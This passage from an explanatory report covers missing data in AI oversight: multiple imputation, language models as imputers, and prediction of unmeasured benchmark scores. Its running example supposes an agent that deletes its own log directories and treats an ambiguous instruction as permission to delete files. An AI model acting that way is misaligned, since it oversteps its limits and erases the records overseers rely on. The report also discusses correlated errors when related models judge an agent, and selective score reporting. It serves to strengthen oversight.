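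The fraction of missing information can also be larger than the share of data lost. In the case where the software cut off long sessions, filling by session length gives an estimate of 1.26%, with an interval of 0.98% to 1.54%, and the fraction is 0.40. Only 20% of the sessions are missing, but most of them are long, and long sessions account for most of the violations. Reporting only the 20% would therefore understate the missing information by half.

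The fraction of missing information also depends on the question. The company's policy concerns the share of violations in these 10,000 sessions. That share has no sampling uncertainty, because real verdicts on all 10,000 would determine it exactly. For this share, $\bar U$ is zero after the disk failure and $T$ equals $B$. The interval shrinks to 0.90%–1.10%, and the fraction of missing information is 1, because all the remaining uncertainty comes from the lost transcripts.

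### Proper imputation

Rubin's rules require filled values that vary by the right amount. Rubin called an imputation procedure "proper" if it meets certain conditions, which the textbook reduces to three. Averaged over the different patterns of gaps that could occur in the same complete table, $\bar Q$ should match the estimate from the complete table, $\bar U$ should match that estimate's variance, and $B$ should reflect how much $\bar Q$ varies from one pattern to another. If $B$ is somewhat too large, the intervals are still safe, and the textbook calls the procedure "confidence proper".

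Deterministic fills fail the last condition. If every round enters the most likely value, or the same average, every round gives the same estimate, so $B$ is zero and the method treats the guesses as certain.

Random fills can fail it too. Copying 2,000 verdicts at random from the 8,000 observed ones (the third row of the table) treats 1.0% as the exact violation rate, when it is only an estimate. A simple fix is the approximate Bayesian bootstrap, which starts each round by drawing 8,000 verdicts with replacement from the 8,000 observed ones, then draws the 2,000 fills from that new set. The violation rate in the new set varies slightly from round to round, which restores the missing part of the uncertainty.

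In this example, if a share $f$ of the sessions is lost, skipping that step makes the stated variance $1-f^2$ times what it should be. The variance is 4% too low when a fifth of the sessions are lost, which hardly matters, but 64% too low when four fifths are lost, and a nominal 95% interval then contains the true rate only about 76% of the time. In AI oversight, model judges often supply far more than a fifth of the labels, so skipping the step could matter a great deal.

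Sampling several answers from a language model does not solve this by itself. The answers vary, but the model's weights are the same in every round, just as the rate is always 1.0% in the third row. In the survey experiments by Holtdirk and colleagues, only one method, a standard statistical one, drew new model parameters, so the language models' intervals left out uncertainty about the parameters. *Maximum Likelihood Multiple Imputation* (von Hippel and Bartlett, 2021) shows that imputing with fixed parameters can also give consistent standard errors, but this requires a different variance formula.

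### When a vendor fills the logs and an auditor analyses them

Rubin (1996), in *Multiple Imputation After 18+ Years*, explains that he designed the method for public databases, where one organisation fills the gaps and others analyse the data. These analysts generally have only software for complete data and know little about why values are missing. AI oversight could easily come to work the same way, with a vendor filling the gaps in a company's logs and an auditor later receiving the completed tables.

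Suppose the auditor wants to know whether agents with shell access (permission to run commands on the computer) break more rules. Half of the 10,000 sessions had shell access, and the disk failure destroyed 1,000 transcripts from each half. Among the surviving sessions, reviewers found 64 violations in the 4,000 with shell access (1.6%) and 16 in the 4,000 without (0.4%), a difference of 1.2 percentage points.

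The vendor never received the column for shell access, so it fills both groups at the overall rate of 1.0%, which adds about 10 violations to each. The completed table then shows 74 violations in 5,000 sessions with access (1.48%) and 26 in 5,000 without (0.52%). The overall rate is still correct, but the difference has shrunk by a fifth, to 0.96 points, because the filled fifth of the data contains no connection between access and violations.

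More rounds of filling do not help, since every round has the same fault, and more data makes the problem worse. With 10,000 sessions, the auditor's interval is wide enough to include the correct difference of 1.2 points, but with 100,000 sessions in the same proportions, it would run from about 0.8 to 1.1 points and exclude it. The auditor would do better to drop the fills and compare the surviving sessions, which requires the indicator $R$.

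Meng (1994), in *Multiple-Imputation Inferences with Uncongenial Sources of Input*, called an analysis "uncongenial" when it does not fit the model that produced the imputed values. An analysis is congenial if some Bayesian model would give the analyst's estimate and variance when the data are complete, and would also predict the missing values in the same way as the imputer's model. Rubin's rules then give the result that this Bayesian model would have produced from the observed data. Xie and Meng regard uncongeniality as the norm. Even if an imputer's model happened to suit one auditor's analysis, it would probably not suit the next auditor's.

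The harm depends on whether the vendor's model or the auditor's analysis makes more restrictive assumptions. If the vendor's model allows for differences that the auditor ignores, the auditor's intervals are generally valid, though they may be wider than necessary. If the vendor's model rules out a difference that the auditor wants to study, the result may not be valid. Murray (2018), in *Multiple Imputation*, therefore advises imputers to include as many variables as possible, because an irrelevant variable slightly reduces precision, while a missing one can make the analysis wrong. Xie and Meng add that analysts have almost no chance of correcting, or even suspecting, an overly restrictive fill. The auditor in the example would need a list of the variables that the vendor's model used, which for a language model means everything in the prompt.

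### Fay's objection to the variance formula

In 1991 and 1992, the statistician Robert Fay pointed out that Rubin's variance formula can be wrong even when the imputer's model is correct and the analyst uses a valid method.

The shell-access example can also show this. Suppose access makes no difference and the true rate is 1.0% in both groups. The vendor was then right to ignore access, though it is still reasonable for the auditor to check whether it matters. The fills pull the two groups' estimated rates together, so the estimated difference varies less between samples, with a true variance of about $3.2\times10^{-6}$. Rubin's formula gives about $4.8\times10^{-6}$, which is 50% too high, because it counts the random fills as noise but leaves out the precision gained from the vendor's correct assumption. The 95% interval is therefore too wide and contains the true difference about 98%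 of the time.

*Comment on "Analysis of Longitudinal Trials With Protocol Deviations"* describes an extreme case in which every patient in the treatment arm of a drug trial departs from the protocol, and the imputer assumes that their final outcomes follow the same distribution as in the reference arm. The estimated treatment effect is then zero in every repetition of the trial, so its true variance is zero, but Rubin's formula still gives a positive variance. The overstatement is smaller in more ordinary cases. In simulations in *Fractional Imputation in Survey Sampling* (2015), the formula overstated the variances for five subgroups by 17% to 48%, and the interval for the population mean covered the true value 98.3% of the time.

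Rubin answered that critics had misunderstood either the method's purpose or the theory. The purpose is to let users with limited knowledge and simple software compute intervals that contain the true value at least as often as stated. By that standard, a 95% interval with 98% coverage is acceptable.

Meng replied that the imputer often knows things the user does not, and that the usual combining rules typically do better than anything users could get from the incomplete data. This is true in the shell-access example, where an auditor who dropped the fills would get a variance of $4.95\times10^{-6}$, slightly more than Rubin's inflated $4.8\times10^{-6}$. The inflated interval is therefore still better if the vendor's assumption is correct.

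That condition is the weak point in both replies. Rubin wrote that the data constructor is generally responsible for modelling the missing data correctly, and Manski objects that Rubin offered no evidence that constructors can do this. A public statistics agency at least has decades of experience with its own surveys, but a vendor that uses a language model to fill gaps in agent logs has much less experience to draw on. The auditor also has little way to check whether the vendor modelled the missing data correctly.

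Rubin's formula can also understate the variance, which is the more dangerous error. In an example from Xie and Meng with numerical scores, the missing scores have the same mean as the observed ones but a different spread. The imputer correctly accounts for this when filling them in, and the analyst averages all the scores. With a fifth of the scores missing, Rubin's variance is 96% too high if the missing scores have twice the standard deviation of the observed ones, and 24% too low if they have half.

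In *Robust variance estimation for multiple imputation using predictive mean matching or parametric imputation models*, Yu, D'Agostino McGowan and Williamson (2026) simulated data on infants and toddlers, deleted 60% of the toddlers' outcomes, and estimated how the outcome changed with age. The imputation model assumed that the outcome's spread was the same at all ages. When the spread actually grew with age, coverage of nominal 95% intervals fell as low as 72%. When the spread shrank with age, coverage rose to 99.9%.

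The simplest of several remedies is Xie and Meng's, in which the analyst adds the two standard errors, $\sqrt{\bar U}+\sqrt{B}$, instead of the variances. With many rounds of filling, this sum is never smaller than the true standard error, however uncongenial the models are, as long as both are broad enough to include the truth. In the disk-failure case, it widens the interval from 0.78–1.22% to 0.71–1.29%. The extra width seems acceptable for an auditor who cannot see how the vendor made the fills.

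Yu and colleagues instead use a formula that Robins and Wang published in 2000. In the simulations with 1,000 children, it brought coverage to between 94% and 96%, but with 150 children coverage sometimes fell to about 90%. The formula requires details of how the imputation model was fitted, which a vendor using a closed language model could hardly provide. Analysts can also resample the original data and repeat the imputation and analysis each time. *Bootstrap Inference for Multiple Imputation under Uncongeniality and Misspecification* (2019) examines this approach, which would be expensive if each repetition required thousands of new calls to a language model.

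None of these methods changes the estimate itself. Murray quotes the statistician Jerome Reiter, who said that in his experience very low coverage comes more often from biased fills than from a biased variance formula. In one of the simulations by Yu and colleagues, high outcomes were less likely to be recorded, a departure from MAR that the imputation model did not account for. Intervals from both formulas were about the right width, but they were centered on biased estimates and contained the true value only about 64% of the time.

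## How well AI models perform as imputers

Reiter's experience suggests that biased fills are the usual cause of misleading intervals, so it matters how good an AI model's fills are. Researchers test this by deleting known values, letting the model fill the gaps, and comparing its fills with the original data. Several such tests appeared in 2026, and their results differ on whether language models beat older statistical methods, largely because they used different measures of success.

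### Accurate fills can spoil a table

Filling in every lost session as "no violation" would pass an accuracy check but give the wrong violation rate. Filling in the most likely value can also distort the relationships between variables.

In the disk failure example with the permission system's alerts, 72 of the 100 surviving sessions with an alert contained a violation. The most likely verdict is "violation" for the 25 lost sessions with an alert and "no violation" for the other 1,975 lost sessions. If the lost sessions resemble the surviving ones, about 9 of these verdicts are wrong. If each verdict is instead drawn at random, with a 72% chance of "violation" after an alert and a 0.1% chance otherwise, about 14 are wrong.

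Random draws are less accurate than the likeliest verdicts, but they give a better table. Among the reviewed sessions, the alerts miss 8 of 80 violations, or 10%, and random draws keep that share at about 10%. Filling in the likeliest verdicts lowers it to 8 of 105, or 7.6%, because the filled rows have a violation exactly when they have an alert. This makes the alerts look more reliable than they are.

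Holtdirk and colleagues found a much larger effect with TabPFN. *One Pipeline, Many Transformers* (2025) describes TabPFN as a neural network, pretrained on millions of generated datasets, that predicts values in a new table without further training. When Holtdirk and colleagues drew each imputed value from TabPFN's predicted probabilities, 90% of the nominal 95% intervals contained the right value, compared with 42% when they always used its most likely answer.

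### Coverage when half the answers are missing

The main experiment by Holtdirk and colleagues used 140 questions from a US opinion panel run by the Pew Research Center. Together with three further surveys, it produced more than 5 million imputed answers. For each question, they took 500 people who had answered it and deleted half of the answers in five different ways. One was random (MCAR). In two, the chance of deletion rose or fell with a person's political ideology, which stayed in the data (MAR). In the other two, it rose or fell with the deleted answer itself (MNAR).

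They then filled the gaps, estimated how strongly the answer was related to political ideology, and checked whether the 95% interval contained the value for the full pool of respondents. With most methods, they filled each gap five times and combined the results using Rubin's rules.

The language models received each person's demographic details as text. In some versions, the prompt also included data from the 10 or 100 most similar people who had answered the question. The model's response listed a probability for each possible answer, and a program sampled the imputed answers from those probabilities. The main statistical method used for comparison was predictive mean matching, which predicts the missing answer by regression and then copies the real answer of someone with a similar prediction.

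| Treatment of the deleted answers | Coverage, MCAR | Coverage, MAR | Coverage, MNAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out people with a deleted answer | 95.7% | 91.4% | 88.6% |
| Qwen3-30B, no examples | 63.6% | 59.6% | 68.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b, no examples | 76.3% | 65.1% | 77.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b, 100 examples | 90.6% | 88.2% | 87.5% |
| TabPFN | 94.3% | 88.6% | 86.1% |
| Predictive mean matching | 95.7% | 95.4% | 88.4% |

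Both language models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Alibaba's smaller Qwen3-30B, have weights that anyone can download. Without examples, intervals based on gpt-oss-120b missed the right value about a quarter of the time under MCAR and a third of the time under MAR, when they should miss it one time in twenty. Adding examples closed most of this gap. Leaving out the people with a deleted answer still gave higher coverage in all three columns than gpt-oss-120b with 100 examples, but also a somewhat larger typical error.

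The results in the MNAR column are probably better than anyone estimating a violation rate would get. Deleting answers according to their own value does not bias this kind of regression if the relation is a straight line, so leaving out people with missing answers still works fairly well. But the same kind of deletion does bias a rate. When the agent deleted its own log directories, leaving out the lost sessions gave a violation rate of 1.0% instead of 2.4%.

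With 100 examples, intervals based on gpt-oss-120b were 16% to 27% narrower than those from predictive mean matching. The model's fixed weights may contribute to poor coverage, but bias seems to matter more. Holtdirk and colleagues repeated the experiment 100 times for two questions, using Qwen3-30B with 100 examples. One question asked how being ambitious affects a woman's chances of getting a top business job. Under MCAR, the intervals contained the right value 19% of the time, compared with 93% for predictive mean matching. They were wide enough to account for the variation between samples but were centered too far from the right value. On the other question, about how often people come across doctored videos, coverage was 96%.

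Holtdirk and colleagues chose these two questions as extremes, but coverage also varied across whole surveys. With gpt-oss-120b and 100 examples, coverage fell to 76% on the worst of the 14 Pew surveys, while with predictive mean matching it never fell below 86%. The lowest figures came from surveys on race and on gender and leadership. A company has no obvious way to know in advance whether its agents' rule violations will be easy or hard for the model to impute.

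Asking the model several times may not reveal the problem either. In *LLMs as Implicit Imputers*, van Buuren (2026) argues that a good imputer's answers should spread out as information disappears. He gave OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini 400 questions, each with a paragraph containing the answer, then removed more and more of the paragraph and collected ten answers for each version. Their entropy, a measure of how widely the answers spread, rose as the text disappeared. The share of the most common answer was a worse warning sign. Among 148 questions that the full paragraph settled, accuracy fell to 5% without the paragraph, but the most common answer still made up 52% of responses.

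In 41 of the 400 cases, the model was right with the paragraph and gave essentially the same wrong answer every time without it. For example, without the paragraph it answered that "AFC" stands for the Asian Football Confederation, when the paragraph was about the American Football Conference. The variation between draws is close to zero for such questions, so Rubin's rules would add almost no variance to account for the missing information. GPT-4o-mini is a small, old model, and newer ones may make this mistake less often, but an analyst who sees ten identical answers still cannot tell from their agreement whether they are correct.

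### Choosing an imputer by its accuracy

A company that chooses an imputer by accuracy, which is easy to compute, may not get the one with the best coverage or the smallest error in the final estimate. Holtdirk and colleagues ran Qwen3-30B in 84 configurations with different prompts and examples, then ranked the configurations by accuracy, by coverage, and by error in the final estimate. The accuracy ranking had a correlation of at most 0.32 with the other two, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Even a perfect measure could not have reached 1, because rankings by coverage or error from one half of the data correlated only 0.58 to 0.69 with the same rankings from the other half.

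Part of the reason, as in the alerts example, is that some configurations drew each imputed value from stated probabilities. This lowers accuracy by design but preserves the spread of the answers.

The correlation between accuracy and error is not always weak. For the smaller Qwen3-8B, accuracy correlated with the error about as strongly as chance variation allowed. Holtdirk and colleagues also compared ten imputation methods by macro-F1, a measure similar to accuracy that weights rare and common answers equally. The ranking by macro-F1 correlated 0.83 with the ranking by error under MAR, but 0.01 under MNAR.

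Comparing the distribution of imputed answers with that of the deleted answers was no better a guide when data were missing not at random (MNAR). When people with certain answers are more likely to be missing, a method that learns from the remaining answers reproduces their skewed distribution. Language models given no examples avoid this problem and came closest to the true distribution, but they had some of the lowest coverage because an imputed answer must also be consistent with the person's other characteristics. Accuracy is therefore a usable guide under some conditions, but a company cannot determine from the records alone whether those conditions hold.

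### Studies that favour language models

Studies disagree partly because they use different measures. In the Pew experiment, gpt-oss-120b with 100 examples had a slightly smaller typical error in the final estimate than predictive mean matching under all three missingness mechanisms, although the differences could be due to chance. The two methods were therefore about equal on error, but predictive mean matching had better coverage under MCAR and MAR.

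*Large Language Models for Missing Data Imputation* (Mangussi, Pereira and colleagues, 2026) tested imputation on 20 public datasets with up to 20% of the values deleted. It measured error as the distance between the imputed value and the deleted one, as a share of the variable's range. With 20% of values missing completely at random (MCAR), the error was 0.185 for Gemini 3.0 Flash and 0.188 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The best older method, missForest, which predicts missing values with many decision trees, had an error of 0.242. The two language models also had the lowest errors when values were missing not at random (MNAR).

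The choice of datasets explains much of this lead. Mangussi and colleagues chose the datasets by asking Gemini to name 20, so the list includes classics such as the Iris flower measurements, which may well have been in the models' training data. On nine artificial datasets, the ranking reversed. MICE, a standard method that predicts each column from the others, had an error of 0.169 under MCAR, compared with 0.208 for Gemini and 0.225 for Claude. MICE also had the lowest error under MAR, and the methods performed about equally under MNAR.

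This could mean that the models had memorised the public data, or that they used the meaning of column names such as "age" and "blood pressure". The artificial tables offered neither advantage, so results on them can't show which explanation is right. The answer matters for agent logs, which have meaningful column names but contain values the model has never seen. Memorisation is also a concern when a language model predicts a benchmark score. In Holtdirk and colleagues' work, gpt-oss-120b with 100 examples still reached at least 90% coverage on a US health survey published after its training ended, but it did worse than predictive mean matching on two later Pew surveys about politics.

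The baselines differ too. Mangussi and colleagues ran MICE with the default settings of a common software library, which fill each gap once with a predicted value. Holtdirk and colleagues used a version that draws new parameters and fills each gap five times. Beating the first version is therefore weak evidence that a model would beat the second.

Health records pose a harder problem, because doctors often order a test only when they suspect something. In *Joint Treatment Effect Estimation from Incomplete Healthcare Data*, Jullian Parra, Catalan Cerezo and colleagues (2026) added ten artificial lab values to real patient records and deleted 30%, 50% or 80% of them under a missing-not-at-random (MNAR) pattern. Each language model wrote a program to fill in the missing values rather than filling them in itself. It received a score based on values hidden from the program and revised the code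 over 20 rounds. This helps oversight because an auditor can read the program and run it again.

Programs written by GPT-5.4 had the smallest average error at every level of missing data. With 80% of values missing, their error was 18% lower than missForest's. But they also raised the correlation between the lab values and the patients' outcome by 0.159, about twice as much as missForest did. Ranking the methods by their error in the estimated treatment effect gave a different order from either of these measures. With half the values missing, repeating each patient's last known value gave the closest estimate, even though it had the largest average error of the six methods. This may be luck, because the treatment estimates varied so much between training runs.

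None of the six was a multiple-imputation method, which matters for the uncertainty estimates. Jullian Parra and colleagues also used their approach on the records of 6,114 Swiss patients to compare two classes of diabetes drugs. They estimated a difference in weight loss of 0.98 kg, with an interval of 0.96 to 1.01. A randomised trial of one drug from each class had found a difference of 1.06 kg, with an interval of 0.36 to 1.76. A larger sample narrows an interval, but their bootstrap analysis resampled patients from a table they had filled only once, so it treated the filled values as observed, even though more than half the values were missing for some measurements.

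In *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?*, Wang, Guo and McCarty (2026) provide weaker evidence. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to fill gaps in a post-hurricane survey of Florida residents, who answered on a five-point scale. Their method beat missForest in only one of four scenarios, with a typical error of 1.439 against 1.496, and they did not test whether the difference could be due to chance. In that scenario, they deleted the answers to a whole block of questions for people with at least two signs of vulnerability, such as low income or poor health. By the definitions used here, the gap is MAR because everyone had answered the questions that define those signs, though the paper calls it MNAR.

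The breakdown by group is more useful. In another scenario, the values imputed with a simpler prompt had an average bias of zero. These values overestimated the answers of less vulnerable people by 0.34 points and underestimated those of vulnerable people by 0.41, so the errors cancelled out. A violation rate calculated with imputed values could likewise be right overall even if it were wrong for every type of session.

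The 2026 studies are therefore compatible. A strong language model can often come close to the missing value, especially when the data are familiar, but that does not make an interval computed from its imputed values trustworthy. For ordinary tables, statistical methods are safer and much cheaper. The choice is harder when data are missing not at random (MNAR) because, as Holtdirk and colleagues point out, a standard method then relies on an assumption nobody can check, and the outside knowledge a language model relies on is equally hard to check.

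### Agreement among several models

A company might ask three models for the same missing value and trust the answer if they agree. This idea has a basis in classical results that Dell and Rambachan describe for yes-or-no labels. If at least three sources all do better than chance and err independently of one another, their pattern of agreement is enough to calculate how often each one is wrong, without checking a sample by hand.

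Agreement between models is strong evidence only if their errors are largely independent, which is doubtful. Dell and Rambachan note that leading models have similar architectures, are trained on overlapping text and go through similar tuning, and that some are trained directly on the output of others. They cite evidence that models fail on the same benchmark items and that more capable models make more similar errors. Agreement may therefore become less informative as models become more accurate.

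Suppose three models each give the wrong verdict 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, a unanimous verdict is wrong about once in 730 cases. But suppose half of each model's errors come from a shared cause, such as an ambiguous rule that all three misread. Each model is still wrong 10% of the time, but a unanimous verdict is wrong about once in 17 cases. Adding two more models with the same weakness does not help, because they also make the shared errors.

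Agreement between models is even weaker evidence when the transcripts are gone. Three models given only each session's start time and length would probably agree on "no violation" for all 2,000 lost sessions, the same imputed values that produced the misleading 0.8%.

Using several models can still narrow the range of possible results. Dell and Rambachan suggest measuring how strongly the models' errors are correlated on data where the truth is known, and reporting the range of results consistent with that correlation. For oversight, this requires reviewed sessions similar to the lost ones.

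### When a model fills records about its own family

Suppose the company's agent runs on one version of a model and a newer version fills in the lost verdicts. The filler's errors may then be linked to the agent's conduct. If the agent deleted files because it took an ambiguous instruction as permission, a filler with similar training may read the instruction the same way and enter "no violation". Its mistakes would be concentrated in sessions where the agent broke a rule, so the estimated violation rate would be too low. A second filler from the same model family would probably agree with the first.

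The resemblance could also be useful, because a model that behaves like the agent may be better at predicting what the agent did. The company could use a related model to reconstruct the agent's likely actions, then have people or another developer's model judge whether the rules allowed them, although the other developer's model may share some of the same errors.

This argument extends findings on correlated errors to a new case. Dubois and colleagues warn that judges sometimes favour the output of similar models, which is consistent with the argument, but their warning concerns transcripts that the judge can read. The company can test its own case by hiding the reviewers' verdicts on surviving sessions, giving related and unrelated models the data that would remain after a loss, and comparing how many violations each model misses. With only 80 known violations, a difference of ten percentage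 points could easily be due to chance. If violating sessions were more likely to disappear, results on the surviving sessions may not show how well the models would do on the missing ones.

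## Predicting benchmark scores that were never measured

Predicting benchmark scores instead of measuring them can save a lot of money. For *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) spent more than $300,000 on computing to run eight models on 54 benchmarks. Developers also repeat many of their own tests on every new version of a model. A predicted score costs almost nothing, but it may be least reliable for the models and tests that matter most to an overseer.

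### A table that is mostly empty

Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, built a table of 188 models by 316 benchmarks from public sources in May 2026. Only 7.6% of its 59,408 cells had a score. After merging near-duplicates, they kept models with at least 15 scores and benchmarks with at least 8. The resulting table has 84 models and 133 benchmarks, with 2,604 scores filling 23.3% of its cells.

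The missing scores follow a pattern, since popular models have scores on popular benchmarks and newer models tend to have scores on different benchmarks from older ones. The standard mathematical guarantees for filling in a table assume that the gaps are uniformly random, so they do not apply here. The existing scores are also imprecise. Different testing software can change a model's score on the same benchmark by more than 5 points, and repeating a test can change it by 1 to 3 points.

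### How BenchPress fills a cell

Zeng and Papailiopoulos call their method BenchPress. It is a form of low-rank matrix completion, which assumes that a few numbers per model and a few per benchmark account for most of the table. The rank is how many numbers each gets, and BenchPress uses two. It works as follows:

1. Convert each percentage score $s$ to its logit, $\log(s/(100-s))$. This stretches the ends of the scale, so the step from 98% to 99% (0.70) counts for more than the step from 50% to 60% (0.41).
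2. Standardise each benchmark by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation.
3. Write the standardised score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ as $\hat x_{mb}=\bar x+a_m+c_b+u_{m1}v_{b1}+u_{m2}v_{b2}$. Here $\bar x$ is the overall average, $a_m$ and $c_b$ are offsets for the model and the benchmark, and the last two terms are a correction for this particular pair.
4. Find the values of $u$ and $v$ that best fit the known scores, with a small penalty on large values. The program solves for the models' numbers while holding the benchmarks' numbers fixed, then swaps, and repeats. It does this from ten random starting points and averages the results.
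5. Reverse steps 2 and 1 to turn the prediction back into a percentage.

Because step 2 gives every benchmark an average of zero, $\bar x$ and $c_b$ are zero, and the prediction is the model's average standing plus the correction. For example, if a model is 0.9 standard deviations above average overall and the correction is −0.2, its predicted standing is 0.7. On a benchmark whose logits have an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, the predicted logit is 0.5 + 0.7 = 1.2, which is a score of 77%. Without the correction, the predicted score would be 80%.

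Zeng and Papailiopoulos analysed the completed table and found that the main factor was general capability, with scores on all 133 benchmarks rising with it. The second factor separated coding and long documents from web search and competition mathematics.

They chose rank 2 because it gave the lowest error on hidden scores. Two factors also explained more than 90% of the variation in four fully measured blocks of the table. But these blocks are small, and the one with the most benchmarks (13) has only six models, so five factors would explain all of its variation. In *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, Smola (2026) needed eight factors to explain 90% of the variation in a pooled table of 118 models and 114 benchmarks. The choice of two may therefore reflect how many factors such sparse data can support, rather than how many abilities models have.

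Smola calls an earlier version of the BenchPress table "estimation-limited", because too few models have scores on the same benchmarks to estimate the correlations well. His own, simpler predictor estimates how each pair of benchmarks correlates, then predicts the missing scores by linear regression on the measured ones. On benchmarks chosen by the method he recommends, low-rank completion did not do significantly better than this predictor. *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (Saha, Feitelberg and colleagues, 2026) uses a more elaborate neural network, which predicted better than another regression method on two benchmark tables and worse on two. The network produces a full probability distribution for each missing score, which multiple imputation could draw from, but Saha and colleagues have not yet tested whether those distributions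 are accurate.

### How close the predictions come

Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested BenchPress by hiding known scores and predicting them. Errors are in score points, and each figure is a median:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Half of each model's known scores hidden | 4.6 points |
| Only five chosen benchmarks measured | 3.93 points |
| Only five cheaper benchmarks measured | 4.55 points |
| Newly released model, 1 score known | 9.20 points |
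| Newly released model, 5 scores known | 4.83 points |
| Newly released model, 10 scores known | 2.57 points |
| The 20% of predictions rated most trustworthy | 1.83 points |
| Pairs of models in the right order on a benchmark | 83.8% |
| The same, for pairs at least five points apart | 92.1% |

For comparison, filling each blank with the benchmark's average gave an error of about 10 points. On an updated table from August 2026, with 129 models and 253 benchmarks, BenchPress had a median error of 4.43 points, so its accuracy does not depend on one version of the table.

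The results for five chosen benchmarks and for new models look better than they should, because they count every score given to the program as a prediction with zero error. The typical new model had 34 known scores. With ten of them revealed, the median over all 34 falls between the seventh and eighth smallest of the 24 actual prediction errors. Grok 3 Beta had 21 scores, so its median of 0.5 points with ten revealed is the smallest of 11 errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5's median of 5.7 points is much less distorted, because it had 79 scores. The five benchmarks behind the 3.93 (GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, Codeforces, MMLU-Pro and ARC-AGI-1) were also the best choice for this table, and a different five might be best for another.

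A median also doesn't measure how large the worst half of the errors are. Zeng and Papailiopoulos trained a second model to estimate the risk of error in each prediction from how much different methods disagree and how much related data the table contains. They then scaled these estimates into intervals that contained 90% of the hidden scores and were typically about 27 points wide. Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that scores above 50% on a test of dangerous knowledge. A prediction of 42% with a typical interval runs from about 28% to 56%, so the developer still has to run the test.

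A prediction is more useful for deciding which tests to run first. It can also help check a measured score, because a result 20 points away from the prediction is a reason to look for a broken test, leaked answers or something unusual about the model itself.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos also asked GPT-5.5 to predict the hidden scores, showing it the results of five similar models each time. When the prompt included the names of the models and benchmarks, its median error was 3.50 points, clearly better than BenchPress's 4.63. With the names removed, its error was 4.70, about the same as BenchPress's. Some of the advantage may come from knowledge of what a benchmark tests. But every hidden score in the experiment was public, so GPT-5.5 may have memorized some of them. It can't have memorized scores that nobody has measured, so its error on those may be higher than 3.50 points.

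### Scores that nobody reported

All of these tests hide scores that someone chose to publish, so BenchPress's error on the unpublished scores it is meant to predict is unknown.

Suppose a model scores 6 points above what its general level would suggest on half of the benchmarks and 6 points below on the other half, and the developer publishes only the better half. BenchPress would overestimate the model's general level by 6 points. If an evaluator tested it by hiding one of the published scores, its prediction would be almost exactly right, but its predictions for the unpublished half would all be 12 points too high. The unpublished scores are missing not at random (MNAR), and no amount of testing on the published ones would reveal the error.

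Many blanks have innocent causes, such as cost or a benchmark that came out after the model. Developers have the opportunity to report selectively, but nobody has measured how many blanks result from this. Zeng and Papailiopoulos write in one place that about half of their scores come from sources other than the model's developer, and in another that about four in five come from the developer's materials. They also acknowledge that developers' figures may be optimistic.

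Their data weakly suggest that sparse parts of the table are harder to predict. The median error was 4.92 points when they kept every model and benchmark, however few scores it had, and 3.83 when they kept only models with at least 15 scores and benchmarks with at least 16. This does not show what happens when a developer holds back a bad result, because the scores hidden for testing were all public.

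Shi and colleagues ran every model on every benchmark themselves, so their data don't depend on which scores developers choose to publish. A single shared factor still explained most of the variation, which suggests that the low-rank pattern is not just a product of selective reporting. They also picked 12 of the 54 benchmarks such that every other benchmark had a rank correlation of at least 0.7 with one of the 12, although a correlation of 0.7 leaves about half of the variation in rank unexplained. The table has only eight models from three developers, each run with two sets of agent software. Tests of specialised skills, such as financial analysis and laboratory biology, were hard to predict from the rest.

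The most direct check would be to choose blank cells at random, run those tests, and compare the results with the predictions. A few dozen cells would be enough to reveal a typical error of 12 points.

### Models unlike their peers

BenchPress relies on similar models to predict a model's scores. Predictions for a model got worse when Zeng and Papailiopoulos removed its closest matches from the table (those with a correlation of at least 0.95), and also when the table contained only much older models. Typical error was about forty times larger for the hardest model to predict than for the easiest, and they say that BenchPress cannot reliably predict scores for a model with no close match.

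A model trained in a new way, or one much stronger than anything before it, has no close neighbour from which to predict its scores, and it is also the model an overseer most needs to test. A new version that behaves like its predecessor is easy to predict, but measuring it will probably turn up few surprises. The trial on newly released models provides little evidence about models without close neighbours. It covered 27 models that each had more than 20 published scores, and it ended with GPT-5.1.

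Methods that predict a benchmark score from a selection of its questions have the same weakness. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) tuned several of them on weaker models and tested them on the top 30% of models, allowing each method 10% of the questions. Nearly all did worse than the average score on a random 10% of questions, because the patterns they had learned from weaker models no longer held. The exception was AIPW, which uses the new model's measured answers to correct its predictions.

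Weak models can be unusual too. In the BenchPress table, the scores of low-scoring models were harder to predict than those of high-scoring ones. An overseer should therefore check whether the table holds models similar to the one being predicted, and not assume that only predictions for frontier models are risky.

### Whether safety scores are predictable

The typical benchmark in the BenchPress table has a correlation of 0.97 with the benchmark that best predicts it, which leaves about 6% of its variation unexplained. A suite labelled "Safety" is the hardest to predict this way. Its strongest correlation is 0.62, with the programming test HumanEval, which leaves about 62% unexplained. Shi and colleagues likewise found that StrongReject, which tests how models respond to forbidden requests, added information missing from the other benchmarks, even though most models scored well on it.

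A model's score on one safety benchmark is also a poor predictor of its score on another. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models on three benchmarks. AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks, InjecAgent tests whether it obeys instructions planted by an attacker, and R-Judge tests whether a model can recognise unsafe behaviour in stored records. The median correlation between benchmarks was only 0.22. Llama 3.1 8B had the best AgentHarm score, 0.89 out of 1, but it recognised only 4% of the harmless records in R-Judge as harmless and was second from last on InjecAgent. AgentHarm gives a higher safety score when the agent completes less of a harmful task, so part of the 0.89 may reflect a small model's inability to do the tasks.

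Scores correlate more strongly when the benchmarks measure nearly the same thing. After adjusting for general knowledge, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm and a test that combines forbidden requests with jailbreaks (prompts designed to bypass a model's safety training). The 95% interval runs from 0.17 to 0.97, so even this correlation is uncertain.

Small samples can make safety scores look more predictable than they are. R-Judge and AgentHarm had a correlation of −0.64 among the first seven models, which suggested a trade-off, but 0.02 among all 18. A quarter of random groups of seven had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Some of the neighbours in the BenchPress table are based on even fewer models, and Zeng and Papailiopoulos warn about one pair of unrelated benchmarks with a correlation of 0.99 across five models.

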